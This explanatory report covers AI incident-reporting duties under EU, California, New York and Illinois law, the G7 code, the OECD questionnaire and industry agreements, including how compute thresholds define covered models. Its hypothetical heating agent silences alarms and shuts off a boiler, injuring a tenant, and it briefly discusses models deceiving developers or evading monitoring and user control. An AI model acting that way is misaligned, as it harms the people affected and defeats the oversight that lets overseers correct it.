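# Who must report AI incidents: duties of companies that do not build advanced AI, and how "advanced AI" is defined

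## What an incident-reporting duty is and whom it can bind

An AI incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to notify a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or, under some rules, nearly caused it. Most such laws bind developers, the companies that train AI models. The "frontier" laws of California, New York and Illinois bind only the developers of the very largest models, so a company that merely uses, resells or hosts such a model does not have to report under them. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act places a reporting duty on companies that use AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, and some industries have older reporting rules that apply whether or not AI was involved.

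"Advanced AI" has no single legal meaning either. The three US states set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold for its top tier of models is 10^25. The EU's duty on users depends on the system's purpose rather than on computation, so a small model that sorts job applications can trigger a reporting duty that a far larger one in a chatbot does not.

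California's duty is in force, but several of the others have yet to begin. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), as does Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules on sensitive uses, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

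### Reporting, telling, warning and sharing

"Reporting" can mean at least four different acts by a company: notifying a public authority, telling the supplier that sold it the system, warning the people whom the failure hurt or may still hurt, and sharing what it has learned with other companies, which is usually voluntary. A rule can require one of these without requiring the others. For example, if a contract requires a customer to tell its supplier about faults, but no law requires either of them to notify the authority, the authority won't learn about a fault unless someone chooses to report it.

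The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, meaning whoever supplied the system under its own name. The company must then also inform the importer or distributor and the relevant authorities.

The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. It describes information sharing as a continuing, trust-based exchange of findings and threat intelligence among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the incident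 is still under way.

Warning injured people fits under response, since the Forum lists affected parties among those involved. The scheme has no obvious place for telling the supplier, perhaps because the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are mostly suppliers themselves, and the brief assumes that the developer's own teams will lead the response.

The Forum wants mandatory reporting to be narrow. It argues that broad definitions would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. Companies would tell each other about fewer near misses if doing so could trigger a legal duty.

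Independent research supports part of this. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. Companies are reluctant to report their mistakes to a body that can fine them. However, Wei and Heim propose running several systems side by side, which is not an argument for a narrow duty.

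The Forum's members are also the companies that a broad duty would burden. Their voluntary sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, has so far operated only among the six of them. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier companies and to explore sharing with governments, but its plans do not include firms that only buy AI products.

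### The parties, and who sees what first

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as answer. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a second company, the modifier, trains it further on building-maintenance records. A software firm builds a heating-control agent on the modified model and sells it. A landlord with forty buildings buys and uses the agent, which makes the landlord the deployer in the EU sense. A cloud company, the hosting platform, runs the model on its servers.

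One night in January, the agent follows its instructions to cut fuel costs by shutting off the boiler in a building that an outdated list marks as empty. It also silences the temperature alarms. An elderly tenant goes to hospital with hypothermia. She is the injured third party. She has no contract with any AI company and may not know that software was running the boiler.

Failures of AI agents are no longer unusual. The AI Incident Database's *Incident report 2026 February March April* (2026), a roundup from a public catalogue of AI harms, describes a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents".

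The tenant is the first to know that the heat is off. The landlord hears the complaint and is the first who could connect it with the agent. The software firm, if it keeps logs, can work out which commands the agent issued and in what order. The cloud company can see that its machines are busy and may have stored the traffic, but it has no particular reason to read it. The modifier and the developer probably learn nothing until someone tells them. If the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, the developer may never learn of the incident.

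Other events are likely to be noticed first by the developer, such as the theft of its model or a model evading monitoring during internal tests. The developer is also well placed to spot a single fault that affects thousands of customers, each of whom takes it for a local glitch. A duty on developers alone suits events like these, but it works in the boiler case only if news of the event is passed up the chain to the developer.

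Wei and Heim think that knowledge of AI incidents is probably scattered along the supply chain, and they use aviation as an example. One study they cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the regulator's air-traffic arm filed 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed. The extra reporters therefore helped a little, as much by filling in known cases as by finding new ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so whether it would show the same pattern is a guess.

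The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out EU law's names for most of these parties. The developer is the provider of the model. The software firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system, and it is also the provider of the agent it sells under its own name. A reseller that passes the agent on unchanged is a distributor. The Act's umbrella term, "operator", covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only runs the servers is not on that list. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer sells, hosts and uses its own agent.

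### Two meanings of "deploy"

The landlord in the example is a deployer under the EU's AI Act but does not deploy anything under California's law. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access to a frontier model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The developer does this when it releases the model. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count.

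The Illinois General Assembly's text of the state's bill has nearly the same wording. New York's final law also follows California on some key definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three statutes as "substantially harmonized".

The difference is easy to miss. "The duty applies on deployment" refers to a customer's conduct in one system and to a developer's in the other. When an American summary mentions obligations on "deploying" a frontier model, those obligations fall on the developer, and a company that bought access to the model has no new obligation.

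In California, such a company can report incidents voluntarily. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident, the law's term for the events that trigger a report. Only developers are required to use it. The Office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the others.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

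A duty to report incidents means little until someone has settled what an incident is. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

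- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses, which caused no harm but easily could have, count as hazards.

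These broad categories cover misuse and problems that arise between two AI systems, including agents. A company's financial loss or damaged reputation counts as harm to property. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious AI incident" for grave cases, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but they say many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

The tenant's hypothermia is an AI incident on this definition. If a caretaker had noticed the cold radiators and restarted the boiler before anyone was harmed, the same error by the agent would have been a hazard. Wei and Heim would still call it an incident, because their working definition includes near misses, though they noted that there was no generally agreed definition as of July 2025. The AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm to have occurred, so the near miss would not qualify, although a separate duty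 about risks in Article 26 could still apply if the system were high-risk. The number of reports that companies would have to make could therefore vary greatly with the definition used.

The OECD's wording does not bind companies by itself, and governments choose how much of it to adopt. The follow-up paper, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), proposes a standard form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, that anyone should be able to fill in. The form is meant for both compulsory and voluntary schemes, and the paper does not specify who should have to use it.

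### Measuring a model by its training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another four.

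Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give this formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5×10^22 operations.

An invented model nearer the frontier might have 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5×10^13 training tokens (15 trillion). Then

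C ≈ 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The EU would presume that the model belongs in its top tier, whose providers must report incidents, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California would not count the model's developer as a frontier developer. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

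The estimate is rougher than it looks because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token. For these models, P should count only the active parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of such models, applies the EU formula this way. If only a tenth of the invented model's parameters were active, its estimated training compute would fall to 3.6×10^24, below both thresholds.

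Developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Developers often assume the last figure rather than measure it. For the larger Thomson model, using rates measured while training the smaller one gave a total about 2.2 times as high as an assumed 30% would have. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. The choice of rate made no difference for Thomson, whose total of 4.6×10^23 was far below the EU line, but it could determine whether a model close to a line falls above or below it.

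The landlord could not do this arithmetic, because a customer seldom knows how many tokens a model was trained on and often does not know how many parameters it has. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

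## The G7 code for organizations developing advanced AI systems

In October 2023, almost two years before California's law, the G7 governments published a code of conduct for companies building "advanced" AI. The code doesn't use a compute threshold to define "advanced". The G7 is a group of seven large economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched while chairing the group that year. The code is voluntary, but it covers sharing information about incidents, and more than 40 organizations have since answered a public questionnaire based on it.

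### A definition without a threshold

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers guidance to organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". Its examples are the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and the most advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. It refers to all of these as "advanced AI systems". This defines advanced systems as the most advanced systems, which is circular, and the examples don't help because they use the same superlative.

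The code doesn't list capabilities or set a test score that could be used instead of a compute threshold. It isn't clear how many systems can be "the most advanced" at once, or whether a system stops being covered when a better one appears. A company with one of the best models of 2023 could reasonably think that the code covered that model then but doesn't now.

The word "developing" is also imprecise. The G7 refers to systems as well as models, so in the boiler example the code might cover both the company that trained the general-purpose model and the software firm. The firm built an AI system, possibly on top of a very advanced model, but the code leaves open whether the advanced part has to be the firm's own work. The landlord developed nothing, but the G7 also wants organizations to apply the code to the deployment and use of advanced systems, "when and as applicable". This most naturally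 means that developers should also follow the code when they release and use their own systems, though the wording leaves some room for a wider reading that could include the landlord.

This vagueness matters less in a voluntary code than it would in a law, because nobody risks a fine for misreading it. The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap while governments developed more lasting and detailed rules.

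### What the code asks about incidents

Two of the code's eleven actions deal with incidents. Under Action 2, organizations should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to help users and other outsiders report problems, for example by paying rewards, and to keep records of reported incidents. A landlord could use such a channel to tell the developer about the boiler, but the code does not ask the landlord to do so.

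Under Action 4, organizations should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents "among organizations developing advanced AI systems". This sharing should also extend to governments, other companies, academics and civil-society groups. The G7's examples of what to share are evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around a system's safeguards. None of these is an incident as the OECD defines it, meaning an event that led to harm, although an attempt to get around safeguards could lead to one. Organizations should also work with others "across the AI lifecycle" to inform the public, and should share information with the relevant authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property.

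The code doesn't define "incident", set a severity threshold or deadline for reporting, or name an authority to receive reports. A developer could plausibly claim to follow Action 4 because it publishes its evaluation results and belongs to an industry forum, even if it has never told anyone about a specific failure.

### The companion principles for other companies

The G7 also adopted a two-page text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, for everyone else involved with AI, including companies that only use it. It repeats eleven principles that the G7 had written for developers, which match the code's eleven actions, and states that they should apply to all AI actors "when and as relevant and appropriate". The developers' version had already stated that the principles should apply to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The later text adds that some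 elements can apply only to developers, but it doesn't identify them.

For some of the principles, it is easy to tell whether a deployer can follow them. A deployer can secure its systems, protect personal data, and watch for incidents once a system is running, but it can't test a model during training, and it usually knows too little about the model's capabilities to publish an account of them.

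It is less clear how the principle on incident sharing applies to the landlord, because it still refers to sharing "among organizations developing advanced AI systems". The landlord may be expected to join in and report what it saw in a form that suits its role, or this may be one of the elements that only developers can apply. The first reading fits better with the decision to extend the principles to everyone, but the second is closer to the wording. In practice the landlord can choose, because a deployer that decided reporting was not "relevant and appropriate" in its case would still be acting consistently with the principles.

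The G7 added a twelfth principle for all AI actors. Most of it concerns digital literacy and training, but it also encourages "all relevant AI actors" to share information, as appropriate, to identify and address emerging risks and vulnerabilities. This is the closest the G7 comes to asking AI users to report problems. The principle doesn't mention incidents, but an agent that shuts off boilers because of an outdated list clearly has a vulnerability, so a landlord who followed the principle would at least tell the software firm.

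### The OECD's questionnaire

During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organizations were applying the code. The OECD launched the resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. Once a year, an organization reporting under the framework fills in a questionnaire about its general practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. The organization does not notify anyone of particular incidents, so a company that had serious incidents could still file a good report.

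The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* was for organizations developing advanced AI systems. The OECD estimated that it took three to four hours to complete. It asked whether an organization used incident reports, including those from other organizations, to identify risks. It also asked whether the organization documented its response to incidents and shared information about them with other stakeholders and the public.

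Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, is also open to companies further down the supply chain. The form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, distinguishes three roles, and a respondent can tick more than one:

- Model developers design, build and train AI models.
- Application developers build products or services that integrate a model, and supply them to deployers.
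- Deployers put AI applications into use and typically control them from day to day.

In the boiler example, the software firm is an application developer and the landlord is a deployer. The modifier would have to choose between "model developer" and "other". None of the role definitions depends on how advanced the AI is.

The OECD marks each question with the roles that it recommends should answer, although others may answer "where relevant". The main questions about incidents are divided as follows:

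| Question | Recommended for |
|---|---|
| How does the organization identify incidents and other risks, and how does it use incident reports? | All three roles |
| How does it monitor AI systems after deployment and respond to incidents? | All three roles |
| Does it document the steps it takes to address reported incidents? | All three roles |
| Can it receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, or share them? | Model and application developers |
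| Does it reward people who disclose risks, incidents or vulnerabilities? | Model and application developers |
| How does it manage vulnerabilities, including any reports to regulators? | Model and application developers |

The OECD thus expects deployers to notice incidents, respond to them and keep records, but it puts its main question about sharing reports to the deployers' suppliers. A follow-up question gives a fuller list than the code does of who might need to hear about an incident, including supervisory authorities, business customers, supply-chain partners and people whom the AI affects indirectly. The answers may not reveal much, though, because the main question groups incidents with risks and vulnerabilities. A company whose only channel is an inbox for security researchers could truthfully answer "yes, receiving only".

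Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that the organization is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organization from its list for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its answers, or letting more than a year pass without a new report. Someone outside the OECD would probably have to find the inaccuracy first, though.

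### Who has answered

By late November 2026, the OECD's public table listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 published that October and November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear in both years, as does Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The newcomers in 2026 included RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a French marketplace for freelance workers. Ten of the 2026 reports came from French organizations, up from none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026.

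The school, the transport operator and the freelance marketplace probably use or adapt models that other companies trained, since none of them is known for training large general-purpose models. The table doesn't show which roles they ticked, though.

Fayston's first report is the most informative of these because the school filed it in April 2025, when the questionnaire was still meant for organizations developing advanced AI systems. Other early respondents were unexpected too, since the OECD (2025) described the participants as technology and telecommunications companies along with advisory, research and educational institutions. At least some organizations therefore interpreted "developing advanced AI systems" broadly or ignored it. The 2026 reports are weak evidence of how organizations interpreted the phrase, because the OECD was explicitly inviting deployers by then.

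An organization also had little to lose from a generous reading. For a few hours' work, it got its name and logo on an OECD website. If the label brought a legal duty, the same organization might argue that it did not develop advanced AI, so the table is weak evidence of how companies would interpret such a law.

More than 50 organizations had pledged by the May launch to complete the new questionnaire. At least three of them, Amazon, Mistral AI and the online clothing retailer Zalando, had no 2026 report in the table by late November, although the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

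### Sharing among the Frontier Model Forum's members

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement covers far fewer companies than the G7 code, but the Forum's definition is easier to apply. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, a company's model would have to beat every model that had been in wide use since December 2025 or earlier. This standard rises as models improve, so nobody has to update a numerical threshold. Companies could still disagree about which benchmarks count.

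In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required applicants to show that they could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Applicants also needed a safety review process that could delay or stop a release, and they had to support safety research and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The words "or deploy" might admit a company that served other developers' models to millions of people, but they would not admit the landlord.

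The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards. The members' information-sharing agreement places no duties on their customers and doesn't promise them any warnings. The Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, detecting threats and evaluating models, but not warning customers. A business that runs its chatbot on a member's model may therefore get a safer model without learning what flaw was fixed.

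### The Paris Call

Governments as well as companies can sign the Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima process as part of its groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organizations on the first day, and noted that others could still join. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

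Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Forum and signed the Call. Other signatories include Hugging Face, which hosts models that other organizations built, and Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories affirm that everyone in the "AI ecosystem" is responsible according to their role, but they spell out what this means only for policy makers and for developers of frontier models, a term they don't define. Their commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" covers policy makers, researchers and developers. They don't mention companies that only use AI.

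The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. This information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between AI companies. A company that uses AI might count as one of the "companies" that could alert a government, but nothing commits it to do so. The signatories have not created a new alert system, and agreed only on the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak, which seems fair on incident sharing.

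The Call may help a deployer's staff more than the deployer. The governments promise secure and confidential channels for employees and "other relevant stakeholders" who have reasonable concerns about systemic risks. A caretaker who found that the same agent was shutting off boilers across a city might be able to use such a channel, but one who knew of only a single affected building probably couldn't.

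## The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

The G7 left each company to decide whether its AI was "advanced", but California's legislature set a numerical threshold and attached a legal duty to it. Its law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording, so most questions about the three laws depend on California's text.

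### From foundation model to large frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts by defining a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so one that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside the law, however much compute its developer used.

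A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. If a developer uses 9×10^25 operations on the original run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model because the total is 1.2×10^26, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

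A frontier developer is a person (including a company) that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company can therefore become a frontier developer when it starts a training run, months before it has a model to release.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. The revenue can come from any business, so a frontier developer with no revenue of its own would still be large if it belonged to a supermarket chain with revenue above the threshold.

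In the boiler example, the definition of a frontier developer excludes the landlord, the cloud company and the software firm, because none of them trained a model. It is harder to say whether the definition covers the modifier, which trained the model further on maintenance records.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

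- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

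"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
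- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price isn't property damage under the law. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count unless the model contributed materially.

These definitions leave out some events that most people would expect companies to report to a government. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not trigger a report if nobody gets hurt. The narrowing was at least partly deliberate, since an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, which covers stolen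 weights even if the only result is property damage.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, so it is the only near miss that a developer must report. If the model deceived a customer's monitoring software instead, the event would not fit this category, even if it were a serious problem for the customer.

In the boiler case, the tenant's hypothermia is a bodily injury. If the agent ran on a frontier model, the developer might have to report the incident as a loss of control, a term the law doesn't define. The agent made a bad mistake by shutting off the boiler because of an outdated list, but it was still doing the job the landlord gave it. Silencing the alarms looks more like a loss of control. The case for a report would be much stronger if the agent had kept the boiler off after the landlord ordered it back on, since the definition of catastrophic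 risk includes evading the control of a user as well as a developer.

### Fifteen days or 24 hours

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models. The duty is not limited to events on the developer's own premises, so an accident at a customer's building can qualify. But the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and the law does not require the customer to tell the developer.

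The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It is exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office or the Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 1 January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary without names.

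SB 53 does not require anyone to warn other companies that use the same model about a fault in it. If a fault harmed one customer's tenants, another customer might learn of it only from an anonymized statistic in the yearly summary.

### What revenue changes

SB 53 requires incident reports from every frontier developer. Crossing the revenue line brings other duties:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
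| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model on releasing it | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Not punish safety staff for reporting certain dangers or violations | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
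| Add summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers |

Summaries of SB 53 sometimes don't make clear that its $500 million revenue threshold applies to the heavier duties but not to incident reports. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, describes the law as applying to companies with revenue above that threshold. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, treat the threshold as the start of a stricter tier.

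Revenue does affect the penalty for failing to report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a young lab with billions in investment and little revenue could be at the frontier and still escape the fine.

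### What everyone else may do

A frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents in foundation models below the compute threshold. A critical safety incident by definition involves a frontier model, so the legislature presumably meant similar events in models below the threshold. The encouragement does not extend to companies that have only ever trained smaller models, because they are not frontier developers.

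Members of the public can also report, using a confidential portal linked from the California Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 doesn't define "member of the public", and nothing in it excludes a business, so the landlord could presumably use the portal. But the form has to include the reasons the event is a critical safety incident, and the landlord may not know which model the agent runs on, let alone whether its training took more than 10^26 operations.

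Writing to the developer would be easier for the landlord. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a new frontier model, but doesn't require it to answer them. Still, the developer might be considered to have discovered the incident when it received a detailed complaint, which would start the 15-day reporting period.

The cloud company has no duty to report either, even if a thief takes a frontier model's weights from its servers and someone dies as a result. The developer has that duty. SB 53's whistleblower chapter restrains only employers that are frontier developers, so a caretaker who reported the landlord's agent would have to rely on other law for protection.

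The legislature found that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may warrant further legislation. This finding doesn't mention companies that only use models.

### A start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model

Suppose that a start-up downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 3×10^26 operations. The start-up fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations of its own and sells the result. The total is

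3×10^26 + 10^23 = 3.001×10^26 operations.

The start-up contributed about 1/3,000 of that total, and its own computing is a thousandth of California's threshold. Whether it is a frontier developer depends on how two definitions interact.

On a cumulative reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model is a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the tuned model is a frontier model. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the start-up has trained one. A frontier developer must also have used as much compute as "would meet the technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original run.

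The definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use" on the model. The start-up used 10^23 operations, and somebody else used the rest. If only its own compute counts, the start-up is not a frontier developer and doesn't have to report incidents, even though its product may be a frontier model.

The own-compute reading fits the text better. If the original developer's compute counted toward every later modifier's total, anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition about the person's own compute. That would make the condition redundant, a result courts generally try to avoid when reading a statute. The rule about later fine-tuning still has a sensible purpose under the own-compute reading, because it stops a developer from leaving its own later stages out of the count. The rule refers to changes that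 "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which fits a company improving its own model but could also describe a company improving someone else's.

Curl thinks the statute seems to require counting the base model's compute, but relies on the definition of a frontier model and doesn't discuss the words about the person's own use. Still, the own-compute reading leaves a gap, which supports the cumulative reading. If one company trains an open-weight model with 6×10^25 operations and a second adds another 6×10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.2×10^26. Neither company used more than 10^26, so on the own-compute reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report its incidents.

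SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had one that would have avoided this problem. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The start-up's 10^23 operations are 300 times too few, while the company that added 6×10^25 would have met the threshold if its base model was a covered model.

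Under the cumulative reading, the start-up would have to report incidents, publish basic facts about its model and respect the whistleblower rules, but with revenue below $500 million it would face no fine for failing to report. A large company that isn't mainly in the AI business has more at stake. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a large frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

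Curl also warns that if only a company's own compute counts, businesses such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

The original developer may not fill the gap. *More on SB 53*, from Out of Control, raises the question of whether a developer must update its published report on a model after an unaffiliated company substantially changes the model. The developer may not know about the change, and if the weights are open, whoever made it may be anonymous. Incident reporting raises a similar problem because the duty covers the developer's own frontier models, and it isn't clear whether a copy retrained by someone else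 still counts as one.

Curl hopes that California's Department of Technology will settle the matter, but the department's yearly review of the definitions can only lead to recommendations, which the legislature would have to adopt. The department must also consider whether a company can tell, before it starts training, that the law will cover it. That favours the own-compute test, since a modifier knows its own compute but often not the original developer's.

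### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use California's four kinds of incident, its compute line and its revenue line. Both require incident reports from every frontier developer, and both keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The main differences are these:

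| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
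| Incidents in lesser models | Reports encouraged | No provision | Reports encouraged |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | None | None | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

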